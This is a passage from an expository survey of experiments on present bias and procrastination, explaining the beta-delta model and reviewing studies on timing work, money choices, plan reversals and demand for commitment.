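0.64/δ² < β < 0.80/δ.

Beta is between 0.64 and 0.80 if delta is 1, and between 0.79 and 0.89 if delta is 0.9. As delta falls towards 0.8, the range narrows and moves up towards 1, and below 0.8 no value of beta fits. Unlike the single reversal with $100 and $110, the cycle sets a lower bound on beta, because the person once accepted an immediate cost to avoid a larger one later.

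These figures depend on the assumption about chores. If the unpleasantness of the task rises with the square of the number of chores, the range of beta for a delta of 1 becomes 0.41 to 0.64. But the cycle implies a beta below 1 however unpleasant the chores are. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the unpleasantness of doing the task on each day. The choices on day 1 imply that βδc₂ < c₁ < βδ²c₃, and so c₂ < δc₃. The choice on day 2 implies that βδc₃ < c₂. Both can hold only if beta is below 1.

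The person's choice when all three days are available then gives a bound on beta-hat. On day 1 they expect to do the task on day 2 if 20 is less than 25 times beta-hat times delta, which means a beta-hat above 0.80 when delta is 1. Someone who shows the cycle must therefore have a beta-hat of at least 0.80 if they finish on day 3, and a lower one if they finish on day 1. A partially naive person's beta-hat can be on either side of 0.80.

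Using more schedules narrows the range for beta-hat. Suppose the task takes 15 chores on day 1, 20 on day 2 or 22 on day 3. A person with a beta of 0.7 shows the same cycle, but now expects to work on day 2 only if their beta-hat is above 20/22, or 0.91. If their beta-hat is 0.85, they finish the 16-20-25 task on day 3 and the 15-20-22 task on day 1. The experimenter can then infer that their beta-hat is between 0.80 and 0.91 without asking for a prediction or offering a way to commit.

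However, the experimenter can infer little about a person's awareness from the date they finish without also knowing their pairwise choices, which show what they would have done with fewer dates. Someone with a beta of 0.9 also does the 16-20-25 task on day 1 when all three days are available, but only because 16 chores today feel lighter to them than 20 tomorrow.

### Reversals that reveal awareness in general

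The two people in the example respond in opposite ways to an extra day. In a doing-it-later reversal, the naive person works on day 1 when only days 1 and 3 are available, but on day 3 if the experimenter adds day 2. In a doing-it-earlier reversal, the sophisticated person works on day 2 when only days 1 and 2 are available, but on day 1 if the experimenter adds day 3. Both change when they work, even though neither uses the added day.

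Freeman (2021) showed in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* that such reversals can distinguish naive from sophisticated people much more generally. Adding a date that the person doesn't use can make a naive person finish later, but never earlier. It can make a sophisticated person finish earlier, but never on a date after the added one.

The same reasoning holds for other numbers. Naive people assume that they will later pick whichever remaining date looks best to them now, so adding a date can only make waiting more attractive. Sophisticated people care about an added date only if they would do the task on it when it came, in which case they finish on that date or earlier. An earlier version of the work, Freeman's *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (2016), gives the example of a professor who moves an assignment's deadline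 from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student may start later, expecting to use the extra time well. A more sophisticated student may foresee doing the work just before an important exam, and so finish sooner than they would have under the original deadline.

The result requires that the person do the task exactly once and be able to commit only by doing it. The researcher must also know what the same person would do with different sets of dates, or compare similar people who face different sets. On any day, the person must rank the possible dates consistently, and adding a date must not change how they rank the others. But the researcher doesn't need to know how unpleasant the task is, or even to assume the beta-delta formula. The person's tastes can differ from day to day in any way, for example because a film they want to see opens on Wednesday.

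Freeman shows that if the beta-delta formula holds and the experimenter can choose the costs freely, some schedule will produce a doing-it-later reversal exactly when beta-hat is above beta, and some schedule will produce a doing-it-earlier reversal exactly when beta-hat is below 1. A partially naive person can therefore show both reversals, as the person with a beta-hat of 0.85 does in the two schedules above. One doing-it-later reversal shows that a person is at least partly naive, but not that they are completely unaware of their present bias.

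A doing-it-earlier reversal can also occur when someone sticks to their plans but finds it tiring to resist temptation. That person has a reason to finish a task early, to avoid spending the next day resisting the urge to put it off. Freeman shows that the rule for sophisticated people also covers this case, so the reversal doesn't prove that the person would have broken a plan.

With four or more dates, people's expectations become more complicated, because they have to predict what they will later predict. In one of Freeman's examples, the disutility of doing a task is 40, 60, 70 and 100 on four successive days. Suppose beta is 0.65 and delta is 1. A sophisticated person knows that on day 3 they would put the task off until day 4, and that they would work on day 2 to avoid this. On day 1 they therefore wait, because 60 tomorrow feels like 39, which is less than 40 today. A partially naive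 person with a beta-hat of 0.8 wrongly expects to work on day 3, and so expects to wait on day 2. Since 70 on day 3 feels like 45.5, which is more than 40, they work on day 1 and finish before the sophisticated person. This can't happen with only three dates, which is a good reason for experimenters to stop at three.

The idea that an unused option can cause delay appeared earlier in O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), which models people who choose from a menu of tasks and are partly aware of their self-control problems. Freeman notes that their results on such delay concern the extreme case in which the person never does any of the tasks.

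Another way to test the theory is to measure people's awareness separately and then see who finishes first. Cerrone and Lades point out that this measure must be independent of the procrastination itself, and that researchers had not agreed on one. Freeman avoids this difficulty by inferring awareness from the choices themselves.

### An experiment in which most people worked at once

Freeman and Laughren ran their experiment online with people from a Canadian university's pool of research participants. Of the 89 who started on a Monday, 82 completed all four days and received 25 Canadian dollars. Each chore was to transcribe 40 Greek characters without a mistake, which took the median participant 75 seconds.

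The experimenters arranged the schedules in groups of four called quads. Each quad contained one schedule with all three days and the three two-day schedules made by dropping one day. For every schedule that included the current day, participants chose "today" or "not today". They knew that the computer had already picked one schedule to count, but not which one. Those who chose "today" for that schedule had to do the chores by midnight. The others came back the next day and decided again on the schedules they had put off.

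All participants, including those who worked early, had to log in and do one chore on each of the four days, and they received a reminder every morning.

People who finished on Monday made no further choices, so the later data might over-represent people who like to wait. Freeman and Laughren therefore based many of their results on 52 participants for whom the computer had picked a schedule without a Monday option. Everyone in this group made real choices on at least two days. The table shows how often they worked immediately when they had only two days to choose from.

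| Chores required on the three successive days | Two-date choices to work at once |
|---|---|
| 14, 20, 28 | 90% |
| 16, 20, 25 | 88% |
| 18, 20, 22 | 86% |
| 19, 20, 21 | 89% |
| 20, 20, 20 | 79% |
| 22, 20, 18 | 56% |
| 25, 20, 16 | 49% |

Overall, participants worked at once in 78% of these choices, and in 52% of the choices where waiting would have meant fewer chores. When the choice was between 25 chores today and 16 in two days, 43% chose the 25, which meant about 11 extra minutes of work.

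Freeman and Laughren had not expected this, and they added the two schedules with falling numbers of chores after seeing how many people chose "today" in the first sessions. As a result, the 52% comes from only 28 people. All 52 participants faced the schedule with 20 chores on every day, though, and they usually worked at once there too. Nobody with a beta below 1 and a delta of at most 1 should do that, because 20 chores tomorrow would feel like less work than 20 today.

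The cycle that reveals awareness was correspondingly rare. Of the 82 people who completed the experiment, 50 were consistent in every test, and 29 of those 50 always worked on the first day available. Five of the 50 passed only because they finished before they could make the later choices needed for a test. Still, 498 of the 598 quads with enough data were consistent, compared with about a third if people had answered randomly.

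About 8% of all quads contained a doing-it-earlier reversal and about 1% a doing-it-later reversal. This imbalance could mean that the few inconsistent people were mostly sophisticated, but simple mistakes could also produce it. Suppose someone always wants to work today and once clicks "not today" by accident. If the slip comes in a two-date choice on the first day, the quad shows a doing-it-earlier reversal, because the person seems to prefer waiting when there are two dates but working today when there are three. If the slip comes in the three-date choice, the quad fits neither a naive nor a sophisticated person. No single slip by this person produces a doing-it-later reversal. Freeman and Laughren conclude that they can say little about awareness because they found so little inconsistency.

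### A beta above 1

Freeman and Laughren also fitted the beta-delta model to the two-date choices of the 52 participants. They assumed that unpleasantness is proportional to the number of chores, and allowed for some randomness in people's answers. In the fitted model, a chore tomorrow counts 1.42 times as much as a chore today, and a chore in two days counts 1.32 times as much. So

βδ = 1.42

βδ² = 1.32

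δ = 1.32/1.42 = 0.93

β = 1.42/0.93 = 1.53.

Without the rounding, beta is 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.96. Taken literally, this estimate implies strong future bias, so the average participant would do about 28 chores today to avoid 20 tomorrow.

The fitted values describe the participants poorly, though. In the schedule with 25, 20 and 16 chores, the 20 chores would feel like 28.4 on day 1 to someone with these values, and the 16 like 21.1. They would therefore choose day 1 over day 2, and day 3 over day 1. But on day 2, the 16 chores would feel like 22.7, so they would choose day 2 over day 3. This is another cycle, caused by future bias, and should lead to a reversal once all three days are available. Yet among the 52, only 14% of quads for this schedule on days 1 to 3 contained a reversal. The person consistently preferred the first day in 32% of these quads and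 the last day in 36%. The single beta of 1.54 mostly averages over people who wanted to get the task done and people who wanted to do as few chores as possible.

As is usual with beta and delta, the estimate is uncertain. It could be further from 1 or closer to it, because the data can't show how unpleasantness changes with the number of chores. Freeman and Laughren also warn that if people differ and the model is wrong, as they expect, even the test of whether beta is above 1 may not be valid.

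### Why finish an unpleasant task early?

Other experiments with unpleasant work have mostly found the opposite. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger used the same transcription task and found that people put off more of the work when some of it was due immediately. Any explanation of Freeman and Laughren's result should also account for this finding.

Dread is an obvious candidate explanation, since a person who hates having a chore ahead of them may do it now to stop thinking about it. But dread should also make people do more of their work early when they can divide it between two dates. Freeman and Laughren show that in a standard model of anticipation, any dread strong enough to explain their own results would imply future bias in the other experiment too. A different model of dread might avoid this objection, particularly one in which having any task ahead is unpleasant and its size hardly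 matters.

A wish to avoid more decisions on Tuesday does not seem to explain why people worked on Monday. Finishing on Monday spared them 19 decisions on Tuesday, while finishing on Tuesday spared them only nine on Wednesday, so people who wanted to avoid decisions should have been keener to work on Monday than on Tuesday. But in choices between consecutive days, they worked at once 77% of the time on Monday and 81% on Tuesday. The trouble of remembering the task is not a convincing reason either, because people received daily reminders and had to log in.

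A more promising idea is a fixed cost of delay, meaning a dislike of leaving work for later that is the same however much one leaves. Suppose a person has a beta of 0.7, a delta of 1 and a fixed cost equal to eight chores. Twenty chores tomorrow feel like 14 plus 8, or 22, so the person does 20 today. Sixty chores tomorrow would feel like 42 plus 8, or 50, so the person would put them off. The same person may put work off when dividing chores between two dates. If they are going to leave some chores for later anyway, the fixed cost is the same for any split, so only beta and delta affect how many chores they move.

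This explanation fits both experiments, but participants had to log in and do a chore every day, so they still had something left to do even if they worked early. The fixed cost matters only if people ignored those compulsory chores and considered each choice in isolation. Evidence from other settings suggests that people often consider choices this way.

Freeman and Laughren favour the explanation that people are biased towards getting tasks started, a bias psychologists have observed in a very different kind of task. People in their experiment could not start the task without finishing it, whereas someone who can divide the work can satisfy the urge to start by doing a few chores and leaving the rest. The explanation fits both sets of results, but Freeman and Laughren call it "somewhat unsatisfying", and they proposed it after seeing the data. An experiment could test it by letting some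 people start the task without finishing it. Larger tasks would help test whether delay has a fixed cost, because if it does, people should start putting the work off as the task grows.

Whichever explanation is right, the result is a serious problem for estimating beta from this kind of task. In the example with a fixed cost, the person's beta is 0.7, but fitting only beta and delta to their choices about small tasks would give an estimate above 1. The problem is worse for beta-hat. This person does the 16-20-25 task at once whether day 2, day 3 or both are also available, so their choices no longer form a cycle and give no evidence of whether they foresee their present bias. Freeman's theorem still holds, but an experimenter can use it only with a task that people want to put off.

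### Annoying noise, now or in four weeks

The preference for finishing early also appears in tasks other than transcription and over delays longer than a day or two. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) asked students in Bologna to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise immediately, in two weeks or in four weeks. Students came to the laboratory on all three dates and received €30 after the last one, so listening early did not earn them more money or save them a visit.

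In the first session, the students ranked the three dates. A die roll then determined whether they would listen that day, with a 60% chance if they had ranked it first, 30% if second and 10% if last. Two weeks later, those who hadn't yet listened chose again between listening that day and waiting until the final session.

Because the noise lasts 20 minutes on every date, anyone who merely discounts the future should rank the last date first, whether or not they have present bias. Two weeks later, they should still want to wait, so neither impatience nor temptation can cause a reversal. Of the 161 students who finished the experiment and listened when asked, only 7% ranked the dates from last to first. About two-thirds ranked listening immediately first. Between the two later dates, 84% preferred two weeks to four, so the preference for listening sooner isn't limited to choices that involve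 the present.

Unlike Freeman and Laughren's participants, many of these students were also inconsistent. Among the 90 who hadn't listened in the first session, 41% showed a static reversal and 22% a dynamic one. In addition, 39% failed a test of time invariance, because their choice between "now" and "in two weeks" changed from the first session to the second. These groups overlap, and 51% showed at least one of the three. The experiments probably differ partly because a student's circumstances can change more in two weeks than in a day.

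Present bias would lead people to put off something they had planned to do. By Casari and Dragone's counts, 13 of the 20 dynamic reversals went in this direction. The other seven students had planned to listen in the final session but then preferred the second.

Casari and Dragone also let students bid for the right to change their ranking in the second session. About 38% of the 114 students with usable bids offered to pay. A sophisticated person who feared temptation would have no reason to buy this flexibility, but someone unsure how they would feel in two weeks might. Among students who showed a reversal, 48% offered to pay, compared with 30% of the others, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Only six of the 114 behaved entirely as a model based on discounting alone predicts.

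Casari and Dragone think that uncertainty probably plays a substantial role. Students know how tired or busy they are today, but not how they will be in two weeks. If today is a good day, they may as well listen to the noise now. Otherwise they can put it off in the hope of a better day, and their choice may change when the later date arrives. About 86% of the students ranked today either first or last, as this account predicts, but this is weak evidence because four of the six possible rankings do so. Uncertainty in this simple form also doesn't explain why so many preferred two weeks to four, since they knew equally little about both dates. A wish to get the noise over with would explain that preference but not, by itself, the reversals or the bids for flexibility, so the results as a whole seem to require both uncertainty and this wish.

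The labels "naive" and "sophisticated" also fit people less well if they are uncertain, since both describe someone with a definite forecast of their own behaviour. Coutts and Toussaert (2025) have designed an effort experiment that measures how unsure people are about their future choices. They plan to test whether this uncertainty helps explain reversals and whether it predicts demand for commitment or flexibility.

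Uncertainty can even lead someone with no present bias to make the same choices as the naive person in the 16-20-25 task. Suppose the task costs them 16 on day 1 and 18 on day 3. On day 2 it will cost 10 if the day is quiet and 20 if it is busy, with equal chances. If they can choose between days 1 and 2, they wait, because the average cost on day 2 is 15. If they can choose between days 1 and 3, they work on day 1. If they can choose between days 2 and 3 and day 2 is busy, they wait for day 3.

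If all three days are available, they can wait on day 1, work on day 2 if it is quiet, and otherwise work on day 3. The average cost of this plan is 14, so they wait. When day 2 turns out to be busy, they finish on day 3. Their beta is 1 and they have followed their plan exactly, but the experimenter sees the full cycle and a doing-it-later reversal, and wrongly concludes that they are naive about their present bias.

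## Experiments that repeat the same choice with money and with work

Researchers can look for broken plans more directly with a revision design, in which people choose between two dated outcomes in advance and choose again when the first is due. Such experiments have given different results with money than with tedious work.

### Three questions and three properties

Halevy separates the possible causes of a broken plan by asking three questions. In the running example they would be:

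- Today: $100 today or $110 next week?
- Today: $100 in week four or $110 in week five?
- In week four: $100 now or $110 next week?

Stationarity means that the two answers people give today match. Time invariance means people answer "now or next week" the same way today and in week four. Time consistency means they rank the week-four and week-five payments the same way today and in week four. A static reversal therefore violates stationarity, and a dynamic reversal violates time consistency.

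Each property makes two of the three answers equal. If any two properties hold, all three answers are the same, so the third property also holds. Halevy proves this by applying the same argument to every pair of amounts and dates.

Anyone who breaks a plan must therefore violate stationarity or time invariance. Today's answers can reveal only the first of these.

Halevy put these questions to first-year students at the University of British Columbia during their weekly economics tutorials. The students had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. Each question was a price list with 12 lines. In one set of lists, the earlier payment was $100 and the payment a week later rose from $99 to $110. In another set, the earlier payment was $10 and the later one rose from $9.90 to $11.

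The amount at which a student starts to prefer waiting is the switching point. Call the switching points for the three questions x₁, x₂ and x₃. Stationarity requires x₁ = x₂, time invariance requires x₁ = x₃, and time consistency requires x₂ = x₃. In the beta-delta model with linear utility,

x₁ = x₃ = 100/(βδ)

x₂ = 100/δ.

The first session alone therefore gives beta as x₂/x₁, and the repeated choice gives it as x₂/x₃. A present-biased person with a stable beta should have x₁ equal to x₃, and x₂ lower than both.

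In the main experiment, students knew that they would choose again after four weeks and that a coin toss would decide whether the advance choice or the later one counted. This gave cautious students a reason to answer the same way twice, since they would then get the same payment whichever way the coin fell. Halevy therefore ran another experiment in which students knew only that a second session would follow five weeks later, and their payment for that session depended only on the choices they made then. In both experiments, Halevy paid most students from the $10 lists and a few, drawn at random after everyone had chosen, from the $100 lists.

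### Few students fit the standard pattern

Halevy analysed the answers of 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the other. The table shows how many students' $100 answers satisfied each property.

| Properties satisfied | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
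| None | 24 | 16 |

About 48% of students in the main experiment and 42% in the second were time consistent. Ignoring differences of one dollar, which could arise when a student is indifferent on one line of the list, raises these shares to 60% and 56%. The coin toss alone does not explain the time consistency in the main experiment, because the share would then have fallen further in the second.

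A person with a stable beta below 1 belongs in the "time invariance only" row. In the main experiment, 12 students were in that row, but nine of them were future biased, meaning they were more patient about immediate payments than about later ones. Only three of the 117 students, and five of the 59, had the pattern that the standard model predicts for present bias. These counts don't change if Halevy ignores one-dollar differences.

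The "stationarity only" row contains more people. These students would have looked like exponential discounters in a one-day experiment, but they changed their minds when the payment was due. They make up 18 of the 37 students in the main experiment who became less patient than they had planned. Static reversals also gave false alarms for eight students there, who showed present bias in the first session and then kept to their plans.

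Of the students who changed their minds in the main experiment, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient. In the second experiment, 22 became less patient and 12 more. Neither result differs significantly from an even split.

The average switching points in the main experiment were $103.68, $104.21 and $104.92. Treating these averages as one person's answers gives a beta of 1.005 (104.21/103.68) from the first session and 0.993 (104.21/104.92) from the repeated choice. In the second experiment the corresponding values are 0.999 and 0.988. The repeated choice gives slightly more present bias in both experiments, but the statistically clearest change in the averages is a violation of time invariance, with students demanding more to wait a week in the later session than in the first.

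### Cash shortages and distrust

Students who were short of cash in one of the sessions would violate time invariance. Halevy looked for such students among the 25 in the main experiment who took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, even when they could have had $110 a week later.

Strong present bias could also produce such answers. Someone who needs $125 in a week to give up $100 today would take the immediate payment on every line in both sessions, but would wait for about $105 when both payments were in the future. Only one of the 117 students took every immediate payment in both sessions and was more patient about future payments. Of the 25, 21 took every immediate payment in only one session, which a temporary shortage of cash explains better than a stable beta does.

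These 21 are about a third of the students who violated time invariance. Without the 25, the share of time-consistent students rises only to 55%, so a cash shortage can't explain every broken plan. Halevy inferred the shortages from the students' answers and did not observe how much money they had.

Distrust can cause a static reversal without leading to a broken plan. In the main experiment, 15 students were time consistent but not stationary. Eight were less patient about immediate payments, as expected if distrust were the cause. The other seven were less patient about later payments, perhaps because they expected to miss tutorials near the end of term.

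Halevy ran the main experiment in two waves, and students in the second had seen some classmates get paid. Their average answers did not differ significantly from those in the first wave. But the two kinds of reversal were more closely connected in the second wave, where 70% of students either satisfied both stationarity and time consistency or violated both, compared with 58% in the first. This is some evidence that trust in being paid makes people's current answers a better guide to their later ones, although the first wave had only 43 students.

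### Why money can mislead

Even students who have plenty of cash and fully trust that they will be paid might not reveal their beta when choosing between payments, because they don't have to spend the money on the day it arrives.

Suppose someone can borrow at 1% a week. If they choose $110 next week over $100 today, they can borrow $100 now, spend it, repay $101 when the $110 arrives, and keep the remaining $9. They should therefore wait for anything above $101, even if their beta is 0.5. They should also give the same answer to all three of Halevy's questions, which makes their estimated beta 1.

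Many experimenters reply that people choose as though they will spend each small payment when it arrives, which economists call narrow bracketing. If so, experimenters can still estimate beta from choices about money, but only when later payments are no more troublesome or uncertain to receive than immediate ones.

Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter proposed in 2010 that what looks like beta may be a fixed cost of delay. Suppose a person doesn't discount but values any future payment at $4 less than its amount. They need $104 next week to give up $100 today, which looks like a beta of 0.96. But they need $14 to give up $10, which looks like a beta of 0.71. When both payments are in the future, the $4 applies to both and cancels, so the person shows static reversals just as a present-biased person does. Experimenters can distinguish a fixed cost from beta by varying the size of the payments. The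 average $10 answers in Halevy's main experiment show no sign of either, since students needed $10.59 to wait a week whether the $10 was immediate or four weeks away.

With chores, as in the previous section, a fixed cost of delay has the opposite effect on the estimate and pushes beta up.

### Money that arrives at once

Experimenters often delay the earliest payment slightly, for example by putting a cheque in a student's mailbox later that day, so that both payments require the same trust and effort. But the earlier payment may then no longer be immediate, in which case beta applies to both payments and cancels out of the comparison.

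Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, tested how much a delay of a few hours matters. They recruited 494 adults from two poor neighbourhoods of Nairobi and paid them through M-Pesa, a mobile-money system that all of them already used. In some morning sessions, same-day payments arrived as people were leaving the laboratory, while in others they arrived near the end of the business day, at least four hours later. Within each session, payments on later days arrived at the same time of day as the same-day payments.

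Participants divided 400 or 600 Kenyan shillings between two dates, rather than choosing one payment or the other. Any money they left for the later date was multiplied by a stated factor, from 1.1 to 4. This design, called a convex time budget, helps account for the shape of utility, because someone for whom extra money quickly loses value will want to spread it more evenly. The sums were worth about four to six US dollars, but a typical participant spent about $1.50 a day. Everyone also received half of their attendance fee on each date, so choosing only the early payment didn't spare them the trouble of receiving a later one.

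When the early payment was immediate, people allocated 47.7% of the money to it, compared with 44.9% when it was two or four weeks away. Estimates of beta ranged from 0.902 to 0.924, depending on how the analysis treated people's other spending. When same-day payments arrived in the late afternoon, people allocated 43.6% to the early payment if it was that day and 42.9% if it was weeks away. Beta was then between 0.982 and 0.992, not significantly different from 1. The difference in beta between immediate and late-afternoon payments was significant.

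So if the model is right, the present ended within a few hours for these participants. A researcher who counts the whole day as the present would miss most of the bias. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree. They count eight experiments that used convex budgets to look for present bias over money. Five of these delayed, or may have delayed, even the earliest payment, and only one of the five found present bias.

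Borrowing and saving do not seem to have determined the answers. Some participants had at least 1,000 shillings in the bank, more than the experiment's largest early payment, so they could have lived on their savings and left all the money for the later date. Yet only 14% of them always did so, even when the money would at least double within a few weeks. People also did not move money towards dates when they expected to be short of cash, and if anything did the reverse. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, because 98% said they expected both payments to arrive on time.

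The experiment's main limitation is that people made all their choices in one session, so the estimates of beta come from static reversals. These estimates predict broken plans only if time invariance holds, and the students in Halevy's study often violated it. Balakrishnan and colleagues also ran the immediate-payment sessions in both 2015 and 2016 but all the end-of-day sessions in 2016, so the two groups differed in the years they were tested as well as the hour of payment.

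### Reversals towards patience

A revision design can also reveal people who plan to take the smaller reward but later choose to wait for the larger one. Sayman and Öncüler (2009), in *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency*, found such reversals in four studies. The reversals were more likely when the delays before and between the rewards were short, up to about a week.

Sayman and Öncüler suggest that the weight people give a reward follows a reversed S as the delay grows, falling slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Suppose someone gives a reward three days away a weight of 0.98 and a reward six days away a weight of 0.85. They prefer $100 in three days to $110 in six, because the first is worth $98 to them now and the second $93.50. Three days later, the $100 is immediate and the $110 is three days away, so the $110 is worth $107.80 and they choose to wait for it.

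The beta-delta formula can represent this reversal only with a beta above 1. It can't represent the whole curve, because it makes the weight fall by the same proportion at every step after the first. If many people discount this way over short delays, an experiment that averages them with present-biased people could find a beta near 1 even though few participants are consistent.

### Dividing work between two weeks

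Unlike money, an hour of tedious work can't easily be saved or borrowed. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) therefore asked students at the University of California, Berkeley, to divide work between two dates, and compared their present bias over work and over money. The published version (2015) reaches the same conclusions.

The experiment lasted seven weeks. Students who completed it received $100 in the last week, regardless of how they had arranged their work, and those who dropped out received $10. The two jobs were transcribing rows of blurred Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute on average.

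In week 1, students came to the laboratory and divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2 they divided the same work again online, this time with some of it due that day. They couldn't see their earlier answers. Each week they had to do ten tasks of each job before making any choices. This reminded them what the work was like, and it meant they couldn't avoid logging in by moving all their tasks to the other date.

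For each job, students moved sliders to divide the work at five different rates. If e₂ and e₃ are the tasks they chose for weeks 2 and 3, and R is the rate, they had to satisfy

e₂ + R·e₃ = 50.

At a rate of 1.25, someone could replace 50 tasks in week 2 with 40 in week 3. At a rate of 0.5, they would have to do 100 in week 3 instead.

After the week 2 choices, a random draw picked one of the 20 divisions for the student to carry out. The draw had a 10% chance of picking a division from week 1 and a 90% chance of picking one from week 2, and students knew this from the start.

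Of the 102 students who began, 90 finished. The main analysis uses the 80 who had complete data and whose answers varied with the rate in every week. On average, they assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when choosing in advance, but 24.1, about 9% fewer, when week 2 came and the work was due immediately.

### From the revised division to beta

To turn this change into a value of beta, Augenblick and colleagues assume that the unpleasantness of a day's work is (e + 10)^γ. The 10 represents the compulsory tasks, and a γ above 1 means that each extra task is more unpleasant than the last. In week 2, a student who follows the beta-delta model chooses the division that minimises

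(e₂ + 10)^γ + βδ⁷(e₃ + 10)^γ,

where delta is a daily discount factor. In week 1 both workdays are in the future, so beta applies to both and cancels.

At the best division, the student can't reduce the total by moving a little more work from one week to the other. Setting the two effects equal and taking logarithms gives, for choices made in week 1,

ln[(e₂ + 10)/(e₃ + 10)] = (7 ln δ − ln R)/(γ − 1),

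and for choices made in week 2,

ln[(e₂ + 10)/(e₃ + 10)] = (ln β + 7 ln δ − ln R)/(γ − 1).

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves ln β/(γ − 1). Delta cancels because the student divides the same work between the same two dates both times. The repeated choice therefore avoids the trade-off in which a small error in delta causes a large error in beta. The experimenter estimates γ from the students' responses to different rates instead of guessing how quickly the work becomes unpleasant, but still has to assume a power function.

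Combining the two jobs, Augenblick and colleagues estimate a γ of 1.59 and a beta of 0.888, with a standard error of 0.033. Beta is 0.900 for the Greek letters and 0.877 for Tetris. Someone with the combined estimates and a delta of 1, facing a one-for-one rate, would plan to do 25 tasks each week. In week 2, they would want to do about 21.5 and leave 28.5 for later. Without present bias, R would have to rise from 1 to 1.13 to cause the same shift, so beta measures how much the terms for delay would have to improve to match the effect of present bias.

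### The same students choosing money

The students also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, and received any immediate payment in cash that day. The estimate of beta for money was 0.974 using all the choices and 0.988 using only those with a three-week delay. Both are significantly higher than the estimate for work.

Students allocated $0.54 more of the $20 to the early payment when it was immediate than when both payments were in the future. As Balakrishnan and colleagues point out, this difference of about 2.7% of the money is almost the same as the 2.8 percentage points in Nairobi, where beta was only about 0.91.

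The betas differ because the Berkeley students responded much more strongly to interest rates. In 86% of their choices they put all the money on one date, whereas participants in Nairobi usually split it. A small change in the interest rate would have moved a lot of the students' money, so a beta only slightly different from 1 is enough to explain a 2.7% shift. People who compare the offer with the interest they could get elsewhere would also be expected to make such all-or-nothing choices. The high beta for money may therefore be a poor measure of how these students feel about immediate pleasure.

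Augenblick and colleagues also estimated beta for each student. They classified students with a beta below 0.99 as present-biased, which gave 56% for work and 33% for money. The correlation between students' work and money betas was −0.05. If beta is a general trait, at least one of these estimates must measure it poorly. However, each student's beta comes from few answers, and random errors would weaken any true correlation.

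### Do people who revise their plans want commitment?

In week 4, the students began the procedure again with new work. This time they could choose whether the random draw would favour the division they made in advance or the one they would make in week 5. Choosing the advance division raised its chance of counting from 10% to 90%, so it was a partial commitment.

When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 students (59%) chose commitment. That alone is weak evidence, since 80 coin tosses could easily produce a similar number. Stronger evidence is that the students who chose commitment had revised their plans more than the others. In week 2 they had cut the work due that day by 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 among the others, a significant difference.

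If people revised their plans because they had made mistakes or wanted flexibility, they would have no obvious reason to choose commitment afterwards. The result fits present-biased people who are at least partly sophisticated. It doesn't give a value for beta-hat, because a sophisticated person and a partially naive one could both accept a free commitment.

However, about 91% of students preferred flexibility when commitment cost $0.25, and about as many preferred commitment when flexibility cost $0.25. This may be because little was at stake. The average student who chose commitment had moved less than four tasks, or about three minutes of work, from one week to the next. Augenblick and colleagues also caution that their price list may not have been suited to measuring such small values.

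### Objections and a replication

Halevy doubts that the difference between work and money reflects people's preferences. The students made their advance choices in the laboratory and their later ones online, so their surroundings changed along with the date. The chance that one of the choices would be carried out also changed, from 10% for the advance choices as a group to 90% for the later ones. If people judge each choice separately and weigh probabilities as standard theory assumes, this chance shouldn't affect how they divide the work. But other experiments with convex budgets have found that risk affects how people divide what they are given, and Halevy argues that the unequal chances alone could make the students' choices inconsistent.

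Augenblick and colleagues ran a replication that removed the unequal odds and had each person make choices about either work or money. The estimate of beta for work was again 0.89, which is good evidence that the odds did not produce the original result.

Halevy still has two objections to the replication. First, people who divided money online had to come to the laboratory within a short period to collect it, while those who divided work didn't have to come until the end. Second, the advance and later divisions of work differed significantly only at high interest rates. In the model, the logarithm changes by ln β/(γ − 1) at every rate, so present bias should appear at the other rates too. A smaller effect could have gone undetected there, but the choices may follow a pattern that the beta-delta formula, with its single figure of 0.89, doesn't capture. People may also have revised their division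 of work because they learned between the two choices that they would be busy in week 2, and not only because of present bias.

### Choices that are certain to count

Even when both payments are equally likely to arrive, that likelihood could affect beta if people are drawn to rewards that are both immediate and certain. When Keren and Roelofsma posed a hypothetical choice in 1995, 82% of people preferred $50 immediately to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, the figures were 39% and 33%, so the uncertainty removed most of the preference for immediate money.

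Experiments that pay for one randomly drawn choice introduce the same kind of uncertainty. In the original Berkeley experiment, each division of work had a 1% chance of counting if the student chose it in week 1 and a 9% chance if the student chose it in week 2, so a student who chose to relax on the day was choosing only a small chance of relaxing.

In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) tested whether this matters by hiring online workers to count the zeros in rows of digits. On a Monday, the workers divided 360 rows between that Wednesday and the following Wednesday at five rates, and they did so again when the first Wednesday came. Some workers knew in advance which rate would count. Some learned on Wednesday, before choosing, whether Monday's or Wednesday's choices would count. The analysis covers 180 workers and leaves out choices the workers knew were hypothetical.

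| What workers knew when choosing on Wednesday | Chance that the choice would count | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the rate nor the day | 10% | 0.895 |
| The day | 20% | 0.775 |
| The rate | 50% | 0.336 |
| Both | 100% | 0.281 |

Beta is 0.895 with a 10% chance, almost exactly what Augenblick and colleagues found, but 0.281 with certainty, which is less than a third as large. Suppose a worker plans on Monday to do 160 rows on each Wednesday, at a rate of 1.25. Under the fitted model, they would do about 137 rows on the first Wednesday with the higher beta and about seven with the lower one.

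The raw choices also point to stronger present bias under certainty. Among workers who knew both the rate and the day, many more chose to do less than a tenth of the work on Wednesday than had planned to on Monday. When workers knew neither, the increase was much smaller.

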